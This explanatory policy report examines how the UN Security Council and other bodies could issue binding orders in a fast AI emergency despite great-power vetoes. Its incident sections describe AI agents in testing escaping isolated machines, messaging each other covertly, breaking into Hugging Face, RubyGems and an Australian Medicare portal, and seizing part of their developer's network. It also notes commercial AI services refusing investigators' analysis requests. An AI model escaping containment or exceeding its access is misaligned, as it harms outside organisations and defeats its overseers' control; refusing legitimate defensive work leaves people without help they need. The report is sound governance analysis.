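# Responding to a fast AI emergency when great powers hold vetoes

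## What is a fast AI emergency, and what would a binding response have to do?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes or nearly causes harm. A fast AI emergency is an incident whose harm spreads across borders faster than governments can negotiate a response from scratch. Stopping one could require the same action in many countries within days. The United Nations (UN) Security Council is the only world body with a general power to give every state orders. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block its decisions by voting against them, a power called the veto. Other emergency procedures exist for events such as epidemics and nuclear accidents, and governments can also act alone. It is far from clear that any of these could produce a response to an AI emergency that is both quick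 and binding.

### Three incidents in 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, attacked other organizations' computer systems at least three times. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, running programs and visiting websites. OpenAI says nobody told the agents to attack those systems. The damage was modest each time, but the people who could have stopped the agents were slow to learn what was happening, and governments took even longer to find out.

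The largest case was the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on computers that it meant to keep off the internet, and the agents found a way out. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face's records contain about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The company later corrected the duration. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the first recovered action to the early hours of 9 July, the entry into Hugging Face's own systems to 11 July and the end of the agents' access to 13 July. The incident therefore lasted four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a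 half of them. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, but the few that worked were enough to get the agents in.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with monitoring software that uses AI to separate real alarms from noise. Its staff shut the agents out, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but they could not say whose agents these were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it did not know which model had attacked it, or even whether the model was running on an AI company's service or was one that anybody can download, so an official who wanted to order a halt that week would not have known where to send the order.

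OpenAI had some of the clues much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security investigation after the agents' traffic knocked out an internal server, but the investigators did not understand what was behind it. OpenAI started halting the test runs only on 19 July, after an alert, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. In those six days, the agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, notified the company, and went public the next day. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off.

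Something similar had already happened in May at RubyGems, the service where programmers download shared code for the Ruby language. The security company Mend.io, which helps protect RubyGems, says in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* that it flagged more than 120 malicious packages of code on 11 May. RubyGems closed new registrations on 12 May, deleted more than 500 packages the next day and reopened on 16 May. The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew at the time who was behind the attack.

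The answer came from outsiders four months later, on 11 September, when three AI researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had submitted more than 2,000 of the packages, many of which were collecting public documents from the websites of London councils. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed its agents had been involved and called their tasks benign. The researchers also reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) gives two possible explanations, neither of them good. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its logs even after July, or it found the attack and did not disclose it. RubyGems could delete packages and turn away new users but had no control over the source, and the agents came back with five more packages in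 late May and 83 in three hours on 18 June.

In the third case the victim was a government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a chronology drawn from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Australian agencies did not notice. OpenAI's security team had a record of the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September, and then used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard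 nine days after the email arrived, three months after the break-in.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, New York time, and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government. Officials had not been sure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them the day before, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That report dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents are probably more reliable. The error may have arisen because 19 June in Australia was still 18 June in the United States. The government closed the portal and moved the data, but there was little else left for it to do.

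None of the three was a fast AI emergency in the full sense. Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data, RubyGems lost four days of new registrations, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the Medicare data as not particularly sensitive. These incidents are still the best evidence available of how a worse case might begin, and the evidence on warning times is poor. Companies decided for themselves when to report. After a related episode on a German wiki, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States by then would not cover such events. The problem is not confined to OpenAI. Stanciuc noted that Anthropic, a rival, has reported four cases in which its own models reached outsiders' systems during similar tests.

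The cases of 2026 were easy in one respect. Once OpenAI understood what was happening in July, it wanted to stop the agents and was able to. International law becomes important when a company is unwilling or unable to stop its agents, or when its government protects it.

### Who can give a state an order

The incidents reached the Security Council quickly. On 23 September 2026, the day of Albanese's announcement, the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the speakers. The meeting was a briefing at which ambassadors made statements, and it placed no new obligation on any state. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the two leading AI powers took opposite positions, and the White House science adviser, Michael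 Kratsios, warned that such talks must not drift toward global governance.

The UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty of 1945, sets out what the Council could have done instead. The Council has 15 members, of which five are permanent and ten are elected for two-year terms. A proposal needs nine votes in favour, and unless it is procedural, any permanent member can block it by voting against it. A proposal can therefore fail with fourteen votes in favour and one against. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace.

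All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. But outside the UN's internal business, such as its budget, the Assembly can generally only make recommendations.

States have a legal duty to carry out a binding decision, but they may lawfully decline a recommendation, which is a formal call to act. If the Council decides that all states must disconnect a certain group of servers, a government that leaves them running breaks international law, and other governments can hold it responsible. If the Assembly recommends the same thing, that government can lawfully refuse, although it may face political consequences. In practice, states sometimes defy binding decisions, and a government that already wants to act may follow a recommendation within hours.

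Both kinds of text are addressed to states. OpenAI is not a party to the Charter, and no UN official has the power to enter a data centre and shut it down. International law is mostly made by states for one another, by consent, and it usually reaches a company indirectly. The Council puts a duty on the state, and the state uses its own law to compel the company. Financial sanctions have long worked this way. When the Council orders an asset freeze, each government requires the banks on its territory to freeze the accounts, and a bank that refuses has to answer to a national court. Some states have standing laws for this, such as Britain's United Nations Act of 1946 and the United States' UN Participation Act of 1945. A state without one may have to find a legal basis quickly. International courts can try individuals for crimes such as genocide, and the Council has at times addressed demands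 to armed groups, but neither practice offers a way to make a cloud company switch off a machine.

A government can give orders to an AI company headquartered in its country, but normally not to the owner of a data centre abroad, who answers first to the government of the country where the data centre is. If AI agents are running in several countries, one cooperative government may therefore not be enough.

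### What the orders would say

From here on, "emergency order" means an instruction that governments would have to pass on to companies or carry out themselves. The incidents of 2026 suggest five such orders.

- Preserve the evidence. The AI company and the owners of the servers would keep their logs, the agents' messages and a copy of the model. Ordinary repairs can destroy all this. When OpenAI rebuilt its damaged internal server in early July, it wiped the place where the agents had been leaving messages for each other, before the people in charge had understood what it was.
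- Suspend the model's accounts. Agents work through accounts on cloud services, code libraries, email and the like, and each provider would have to lock the ones in question. Telling them apart from other people's is not always possible in time. RubyGems dealt with thousands of suspect accounts, by Mend.io's count, and ended up closing registration to everybody.
- Cut off identified servers. The owner of the machines, or the network operator, would disconnect them. The order needs a list, and lists age quickly: the agents in July worked from a great many short-lived machines and had a foothold at a second cloud company, Modal.
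- Withdraw the model. Its developer would stop running it and stop offering it to customers, much as OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible for the July intrusion. That works for a model which only its developer holds. If the developer has published the model for download, copies may be anywhere, and the order would have to reach everyone who has one.
- Warn the affected states. Somebody would have to tell each government what the agents are doing, which systems are at risk and whom to call, and tell a person with the authority to act on it. An email to a tip-off address does not meet this standard.

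The orders can conflict. An engineer who shuts down a machine immediately may lose the data in its memory, so the instructions must specify what comes first. Withdrawing a model also prevents defenders from using it. Hugging Face had a mild version of this problem in July, when commercial AI services refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Its staff instead ran a downloadable model on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

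### A hypothetical test case

The following case is invented. It puts every mechanism under the same strain so that readers can compare them.

A company based in state A runs a large number of AI agents. The agents are breaking into computer systems in many countries, including those of hospitals and government offices, and the harm is growing by the hour. They run on rented servers in five of those countries. To end the emergency, the company, the owners of the servers and the governments concerned must all carry out the same five orders within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when one affected government has enough evidence to identify the company and the servers.

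That starting point is generous, because Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it about a week after it had shut them out, and RubyGems waited four months. The 72-hour figure is a little longer than the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems. It doesn't come from a treaty, but a much longer limit would no longer test speed.

Everybody has to comply, because agents that lose their machines in four countries can carry on from the fifth. OpenAI's experience supports this. On 8 July, the day its rebuilt server was ready, the agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board.

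The case has three variants, which differ in the politics and in nothing else.

- In Variant 1, state A is a permanent member of the Security Council and cooperates. It orders the company to stop and asks other governments to do the same. A veto from A is not a danger, and the difficulty lies in getting the other governments to act lawfully and on time.
- In Variant 2, state A is a permanent member and refuses. It may say that the company has the matter in hand, or that foreigners are using a minor accident to cripple its industry. The government with the most direct legal power over the company is now also a government that can veto a Council decision.
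- In Variant 3, two permanent members accuse each other. State A says that a rival hijacked the agents, and the rival says that A released them on purpose. Each has a veto, and neither accepts the other's evidence.

State A is a permanent member throughout because that is the most likely case. The United States and China, the two countries the Center on International Cooperation calls "AI superpowers", both have permanent seats.

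The RubyGems affair makes Variant 3 easier to believe. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, apparently for OpenAI, but an impostor could have typed those letters too. The researchers called their evidence circumstantial, and Constantin reported that RubyGems still could not say who had written the packages. OpenAI settled the matter by confirming that its agents were involved. Two hostile governments would have less reason to be as open during an emergency.

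### Five tests

Each mechanism then has to answer five questions.

1. Legal authority: do the rules that created the mechanism allow anybody to act on an AI incident? Rules written for disease or radiation may not stretch to software, however good the procedure.
2. Binding force: would states have a legal duty to carry out the orders, or could they lawfully decline?
3. Speed: could the mechanism get the orders carried out within 72 hours? The count includes the time it takes to call a meeting, agree on a text and turn it into instructions under national law. A resolution adopted on the second day does not pass if the servers are still running on the fourth.
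4. Reach to companies and servers: would the orders get to the company in state A and to the owners of the rented machines in all five countries, through powers that their governments already have?
5. Blocking: can one state prevent the decision? A veto is the obvious way, but a rule that requires every state's agreement has the same effect, and so does a rule that lets the state that matters most opt out.

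The fifth question covers only whether a state can prevent a decision. If state A loses the vote and then shields its company anyway, the decision has been made but the orders have failed to reach the company, which counts under the fourth question. Changing a voting rule would make decisions harder to block but would do little to stop states from defying them.

A mechanism could fail one of these tests and still be useful. OpenAI's emailed warning took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, and a body with the right contacts might have saved most of that time even if it had no power to bind anyone. The tests also conflict in a way that careful drafting can't entirely resolve. Removing the veto makes a decision easier to reach, but the states that lose it are the ones whose companies and data centres most need to be covered by the orders, and a government that has been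 outvoted is unlikely to comply quickly.

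## What could the Security Council order, and how quickly?

If nine members vote in favor and no permanent member vetoes, the Council can order whatever the wording of the Charter allows. The order's speed then depends on how quickly diplomats can agree on a text and governments can act on it.

### Can an AI emergency threaten the peace?

Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Council can impose measures only after it has found aggression, a breach of the peace or at least a threat to the peace. The first two fit an AI emergency badly, because aggression usually means a serious use of military force by one state against another, and the Council has found breaches of the peace only in armed confrontations, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. A "threat to the peace" is much broader, and the Charter does not define it.

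Deciding whether something threatens the peace is a political judgement, and the Council has wide freedom in making it. A study by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, describes the Charter as technology-neutral because its main rules concern the effects of an act, not the tools used (*Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change*, 2026). The Council has treated piracy, drug trafficking and food crises as threats to the peace, as de Souza Dias (2021) notes in *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*.

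Three resolutions are the closest precedents for an AI emergency with no attacking state. In resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council declared that any act of international terrorism threatens the peace, whether or not a government is behind it. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it took the same view of the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although no particular attack had prompted it. Resolution 2177 of 2014 concerned the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which had no attacker. According to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. Given these precedents, the lack of a government behind AI agents seems unlikely to prevent the Council from finding that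 they threaten the peace.

The kind of harm could still be a legal obstacle. In the Ebola resolution, the Council tied its finding to the danger of civil unrest and political instability. De Souza Dias concludes from past practice that there must be at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm, and considers it unclear whether damage to data alone would be enough. The test case probably meets this requirement because the agents are inside hospital systems. The RubyGems affair, which mainly disrupted a code library, almost certainly would not have. This is a problem because an emergency may seem to affect only data in its first days, when the orders would do the most good.

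The Ebola resolution is also a weak precedent for binding orders. Its operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that set out what governments should do, only encourage, urge and call on states to act. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 do bind states, but they deal with people who mean to cause harm. None of the three imposes binding orders in response to a threat that has no attacker. Nothing in the Charter rules out such orders, but the lawyers drafting an AI resolution could not simply copy an old one.

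### What the articles allow

The Council's mildest option is Article 40, which lets it call upon "the parties concerned" to comply with provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse. These measures do not prejudice anyone's rights or claims, so State A could halt its company's agents and save the logs without admitting that it owes anyone compensation. But lawyers disagree about whether a measure is binding when the Council "calls upon" states to take it, and a country that only hosts rented servers might deny that it is a party.

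Article 41 is the better basis for an emergency order. It lets the Council decide on measures short of armed force, and its examples include interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Security Council Report notes that legal writers have cited "other means of communication" as support for measures against digital networks. Disconnecting a server is similar to cutting a telegraph line. The list is also open-ended. The Council used Article 41 to create the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, although the article does not mention courts.

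Resolution 1373 contains partial precedents for the other orders. Its full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), requires states to warn each other early and help each other obtain evidence for criminal cases. They must also prohibit people and companies on their territory from providing money or "financial or other related services" to terrorists. A ban on providing accounts and computing power to a particular group of agents could work similarly. Withdrawing a model has no close precedent, though an asset freeze is similar in that the owner keeps the property but cannot use it.

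The Council might be able to give orders directly to the company instead of going through governments. De Souza Dias notes that the Council has addressed some resolutions to armed groups and individuals, which on one view means it can bind them directly, and suggests it could do the same with technology companies. In the Ebola resolution, the Council called on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the affected countries. A company's lawyers would certainly read such a demand the day it came out, but a national government would still have to impose any penalties for ignoring it.

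Article 42 lets the Council use force if it considers that milder measures would be inadequate or have failed. The text refers to "air, sea, or land forces", but Security Council Report describes an argument that the article's purpose extends to cyber operations. On that reading, the Council could authorize a capable government to remotely disable servers in a country that could not reach them in time. The UN has no forces of its own for this. Article 43 provides for agreements under which members would keep troops available to the Council, but no state has concluded one, so the Council relies on members to volunteer.

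Under Article 25, UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution's verbs affect which of its measures are binding. In resolution 1373, the Council "decides" that all states shall freeze terrorist assets but only "calls upon" them to exchange operational information faster. An emergency order should use "decides" for everything that has to happen within 72 hours. Under Article 48, the Council can require action from all UN members or only some. Binding only state A and the five host countries would shorten the negotiation, but the agents could then rent machines elsewhere. It would be safer to bind all members and attach a list of the servers already identified.

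Disconnecting a foreign customer might break a trade or investment treaty, but Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a host government's duties under the Charter priority over its duties under any other international agreement. National and regional courts can still strike down the measures that carry out a Council order. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled an EU regulation as it applied to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's terrorism list, because he had been given no real chance to defend himself. By then his assets had been frozen for almost seven years. A lawsuit is a much smaller problem for an order that has to work in three days than for a long-term sanction.

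### Should the Council make laws?

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 were unusual because they set general rules for every state, with no end date, instead of dealing with one crisis in one place. Setting such rules normally takes a treaty, and many governments disliked the Council doing it. In the open debate on the draft of 1540, speakers supported the aim but doubted the content, according to the United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004). Iran's representative, Danesh-Yazdi, said in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Charter did not give the Council authority to act as a "global legislature".

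Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, also complained that the 15-member Council was unrepresentative and could not enforce the disarmament duties of the five members that had both nuclear weapons and vetoes. The United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) records these remarks and the reply from the resolution's supporters, who said the law had a dangerous gap that urgently needed filling. Pakistan still voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously.

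The objection has little force against an order to disconnect certain servers for a few weeks, because even the critics accept that crisis management is the Council's job. It's much stronger against permanent rules on AI. In September 2025, Morocco suggested an approach like that of resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. But a fast emergency order would depend on permanent rules. If the Council had already required every state to give some official the power to disconnect a server, the emergency order could be a page long.

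### How fast the Council has moved

The Charter requires the Council to be able to function continuously, so every member keeps a representative in New York. Calling a meeting rarely takes long. The five resolutions below took between a few hours and seven months.

| Resolution | Starting point | Time to adoption | What the Council wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Same day | Immediate Iraqi withdrawal |
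| 1373 | Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | 17 days | Asset freezes "without delay"; reports within 90 days |
| 1540 | US proposal to the General Assembly, September 2003 | 7 months | New national laws; first reports within six months |
| 2177 | Request from three West African presidents, 29 August 2014 | 20 days | Medical help and open borders, with no duty to provide them |
| 2532 | UN Secretary-General's appeal for a ceasefire, 23 March 2020 | 100 days | A halt to fighting during the COVID-19 pandemic |

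The Kuwait case shows what the Council can do under the best conditions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 660 (1990)* records that Kuwait and the United States wrote to the Council on the day of the invasion. The Council acted under Articles 39 and 40 the same day. It was clear without an investigation that Iraq had invaded, and the main demand, that Iraq withdraw "immediately and unconditionally", required no technical annex or new laws. Iraq ignored the demand, and its troops left only when a military coalition drove them out the following February.

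In 2001, the Council condemned the September 11 attacks within a day and took 17 days to agree on what states had to do about terrorism. The meeting that adopted resolution 1373 began at 10:50 p.m. and ended at 10:53, so the members had clearly settled the text beforehand. Resolution 1540 took longer because it required more changes to national law and there was no pressing emergency. The United States circulated a draft in December 2003, and the permanent members argued over it for months before the elected members saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*.

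The Ebola case is perhaps the most worrying for AI, because the Council was slow even though almost nobody opposed acting. A record 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution, yet the Council took 20 days from the presidents' letter to adopt it. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Council that cases were doubling every three weeks, so the delay allowed roughly one doubling. AI agents that can copy themselves to new servers might double many times in 20 days.

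The Council's slow response to COVID-19 is the clearest failure. The European Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* blames the 100-day wait on a dispute between China and the United States over the source and name of the virus, and on American criticism of the World Health Organization (WHO). The adopted text does not mention the WHO. The United Nations' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN's global humanitarian ceasefire call* put the worldwide death toll at 503,862 just before the vote. A month later, Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) judged that the ceasefire appeal had "fallen flat". Nobody cast a veto during the wait. The governments all wanted a resolution but spent much of the time arguing about wording, and they could easily have the same kind of argument about the origin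 of a group of AI agents.

More recently, in September 2024, pagers exploded across Lebanon, and the Lebanese government wrote to the Council accusing Israel of a "large-scale cyberattack". The Council met on 20 September, three days after the first explosions, and only for discussion. In the test case, the 72 hours would already have passed by then.

### From a resolution to a disconnected server

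After the vote, each government has to turn the text into instructions for the people on its territory. The deadlines in the table give an idea of how long this usually takes. States had until 27 December 2001 to report on what they had done about resolution 1373, according to the Washington Institute. Under resolution 1540, they had six months to submit a first report, which they could fill with steps they only "intend to take". The Council also acknowledged in resolution 1540 that some states would need help because they lacked the laws, experience or money to comply. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) described the resolution as quicker than a treaty but said its effect would depend largely on whether states everywhere carried it out.

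Governments with suitable laws can be much faster. President George W. Bush signed an order freezing terrorist assets on 23 September 2001, five days before the Council voted. Britain's order, made under its United Nations Act of 1946, took effect on 10 October, twelve days after the vote. Twelve days is quick for new financial rules but four times the limit in the test case, even though Britain was a permanent member with experienced lawyers and a statute written for the purpose.

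Finding a bank account is also easier than finding an AI agent. Banks have long had staff who check customers against sanctions lists, and they can add a new name to their usual checks. A small hosting company may have nobody on duty at the weekend who is familiar with Security Council resolutions.

### What the Council lacks

In September 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation, in *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, summed up the Council's position on AI as "Aware but Unwired". It identified five gaps:

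1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
4. It has not worked out what AI means for findings under Article 39.
5. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as preventing conflicts and monitoring sanctions.

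The first gap would be the most serious in an emergency. Ambassadors would have to judge within hours whether a list of servers is right and whether cutting them off might shut down a hospital, relying on state A, the company or their own intelligence services. The fourth gap would also cause delay, because members would be arguing for the first time about whether the harm counts as a threat to the peace.

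The Council would not legally need to name a culprit, provided that it knew where the agents were running. It named none when it responded to Ebola. Attribution matters more politically, as the quarrel over the origin of COVID-19 showed. The second and fifth gaps concern the Council's routine work and would make little difference in the first 72 hours.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation recommends adapting existing arrangements, because a new permanent body would need more agreement among the permanent members than there is now. It proposes regular briefings on AI, more use of expert panels and a clearer position on Article 39. Security Council Report suggests adding an informal expert group, which one or two members could start without a vote, as Britain did for the protection of civilians in 2009. It also points out that any member can raise an incident under "any other business"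 in the Council's closed consultations. Estonia, Britain and the United States did this in March 2020 to raise a cyberattack on Georgia that had taken place five months earlier.

A more modest proposal by Security Council Report may be more useful in a crisis. UN staff would keep a collection of wording on technology that the Council has already accepted, so that drafters could copy from it when time is short. Like the briefings and the expert group, this would save time before the vote but would not speed up what happens afterward.

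### Variant 1

In Variant 1, state A cooperates. Together with an affected government, it could request a meeting within hours and circulate a draft resolution. In the draft, the Council would find a threat to the peace, citing the hospitals, and decide under Article 41 that all states must carry out the five orders. An annex would list the servers and include instructions for engineers to copy a machine's memory before switching it off.

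If nobody disputes the evidence, the Council could adopt this within a day. That is optimistic, since resolution 660 is the only one of the five adopted that quickly, and it was far simpler. The Council would probably have the legal authority to issue the orders, which would bind every state.

The host governments would then have about two days to act. Some could use their own criminal or emergency law, and could have done so after a telephone call from state A, without waiting for the Security Council. The resolution matters most to governments without such laws, which need it as a reason to act and as protection against claims under other treaties. Those governments are also likely to take the longest to turn the resolution into an order that server owners must obey.

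The agents would move to other servers in the meantime, so the list of servers covered by the order would need updating. The Council normally leaves updates to its sanctions lists to committees of all fifteen members, which decide by consensus, so a single member can hold up a new entry. An emergency resolution would need a faster method, such as letting a small technical team add servers immediately and having the Council review the additions afterwards. Otherwise, governments could obey the order fully and still miss the machines that the agents rented on the second day.

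The Council would therefore probably fail the speed test even if every permanent member supported action. It could decide in time, but the five host countries are unlikely to all respond within 72 hours unless their governments already have the power to disconnect a server and know whom to call. The same problem limits the Council's reach. State A can deal with the company, but the server owners answer to governments that may still be looking for a legal basis to act when the 72 hours end.

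## When would a veto stop the Council, and can it be avoided?

In Variant 1, the main obstacle was the time host governments need to act. In Variants 2 and 3, at least one permanent member also has a reason to vote no. Whether its vote can stop the Council depends on the kind of decision.

### Which decisions can a veto defeat?

Article 27 of the Charter gives each of the Council's 15 members one vote. Procedural decisions, which concern how the Council runs its own work, pass with any nine votes. All other decisions, usually called substantive, need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The veto comes from those words, although the Charter does not use the term.

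The Charter does not list procedural matters, but practice has settled many of them. According to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote*, they include holding a meeting, adding an item to the agenda, inviting people to take part and calling an emergency session of the General Assembly. State A therefore could not stop the Council from meeting about the agents or from hearing the engineers who traced them. In January 2022, Russia forced a vote on whether to hold a public meeting about its troops near Ukraine's border. The meeting went ahead because ten members voted for it, although Russia and China voted against. Such votes are now uncommon. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, count 32 at formal meetings, while Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018) gives 153 for 1946 to 1989.

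All five emergency orders are substantive. The borderline case would be a proposal to set up a team to examine the evidence. If members disagree about whether such a proposal is procedural, the Council can vote on that question first. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the four sponsoring governments declared that a veto would apply to this preliminary vote too. A permanent member could then use one veto to stop the proposal from being treated as procedural and a second to block the proposal itself. Diplomats call this the "double veto". SCProcedure, a website that updates a standard handbook on the Council, describes it as central to how the Council learned to distinguish procedural from substantive decisions.

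The Council has sometimes got past the double veto. In September 1959, it considered creating a subcommittee to look into reports of fighting in Laos. The Soviet Union said this amounted to an investigation, which a veto could stop. The Council's president ruled that creating a subcommittee was procedural, and the proposal passed ten to one. Nine members and a willing president could try the same with a team of AI experts, perhaps within a day. The team could study whatever governments and companies chose to give it, but it could not order anybody to hand over logs. The presidency also changes every month, so state A might hold it and make the ruling.

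An abstention by a permanent member is not a veto. The Council has long treated abstentions as compatible with the requirement for "concurring votes", even though the phrase seems to require a yes from all five permanent members, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. SCProcedure notes that resolution 2504 of 2020 passed with only one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. The practice extends to the strongest measures. China and Russia abstained in 2011 when the Council authorized force in Libya. A government that dislikes international control of AI but does not want to be blamed for disabled hospitals could let an emergency order pass by abstaining.

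### Must state A abstain?

The last part of Article 27 says that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) explains that this was meant to prevent any member from being "party, judge and jury at the same time". The duty covers only decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one paragraph of Article 52, on settlement through regional organizations. It does not cover decisions under Chapter VII, so it does not fully resolve Variant 2.

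The omission was deliberate. When the wartime Allies negotiated the voting rules in 1945, they accepted that a great power should not vote on its own dispute when the Council was only helping to settle it, but none would accept coercive measures against itself without its consent. A great power gives up little by not voting under Chapter VI, because the Council mostly makes recommendations there.

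The abstention rule is a poor tool for an emergency. If the Council recommends under Chapter VI that state A halt its company's AI agents, A should abstain, and nine of the other members can adopt the text. But A regains its veto if the drafters move to Chapter VII to make the text binding.

Even under Chapter VI, governments have largely let the duty to abstain lapse. State A could say that the agents have created a "situation" and that it has no dispute with anyone. Australia and Ukraine both raised the duty in October 2014, seven months after Russia vetoed a draft on Crimea. According to SCProcedure, Australia may have been referring to that veto. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, argues that the rule has become more important since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Reviving it would help put public pressure on state A but would not produce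 a binding order. A permanent member allied with state A could also veto the recommendation, since the ally is not a party to the dispute.

### Can anyone get around the veto?

Under Article 99, the UN Secretary-General may bring to the Council any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace. This would be useful if the affected countries were afraid to accuse state A themselves, but it gives the Secretary-General no vote and no way to stop a veto. António Guterres used Article 99 over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023. The Council voted on a ceasefire draft two days later, and the United States vetoed it, with thirteen members in favour and Britain abstaining.

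A more promising idea is for the Council to agree on its response before an emergency. It did something like this in resolution 2231 of 2015, on Iran's nuclear programme. The resolution lifted the Council's sanctions but provided for them to return 30 days after a complaint by any government in the nuclear agreement, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block only that vote, so it would help bring the sanctions back. France, Germany and Britain used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

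The Council could write a similar rule for AI. Once an agreed trigger had been met, the five orders would take effect for two weeks unless the Council voted to end them. State A could not stop them alone, because ending them would take nine votes and no veto. But the permanent members would first have to adopt this rule, knowing that it might be used against their own companies, whereas the risk they accepted in 2015 was to Iran. Russia and China also rejected the return of the sanctions on Iran as legally invalid, so a government that had agreed to an automatic trigger might still refuse to obey it.

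Some governments have promised to hold back their vetoes. France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that permanent members collectively suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocities. The same year, a group of smaller states called ACT (Accountability, Coherence and Transparency) published a code of conduct whose signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution intended to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 100 states back each text. France supports both and Britain has signed the code, but neither country has cast a veto since 1989. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. The pledges would also rarely cover an AI emergency, because AI agents that break into hospitals while pursuing some other task are not committing an atrocity in the legal sense.

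Jennifer Trahan, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Existing Legal Limits to Security Council Veto Power in the Face of Atrocity Crimes* (2020) that some vetoes are already unlawful. The veto comes from a treaty, and no treaty can override the few rules that international law treats as absolute, such as the ban on genocide. She concludes that a permanent member may not use its veto to let such crimes continue. She adds that the Charter requires the Council to act in line with the UN's purposes and principles, and that permanent members are still bound by their own treaty duties when they vote, including the duty to prevent genocide. She suggests that the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion.

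Critics reply that the drafters wrote one limit into Article 27, the duty to abstain, and could have added others. They also doubt that a ban on committing genocide obliges a government to vote for a particular resolution. Trahan's argument seems strongest when a permanent member is helping the perpetrators, but even then no body can cancel a vote. The Council's president would count the veto and declare the draft defeated, and a court opinion would come months or years later. The argument also depends on atrocity crimes. The duty of states not to knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states is closer to the AI case, but it lacks the absolute status that Trahan's first argument relies on.

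### Where do the permanent members stand?

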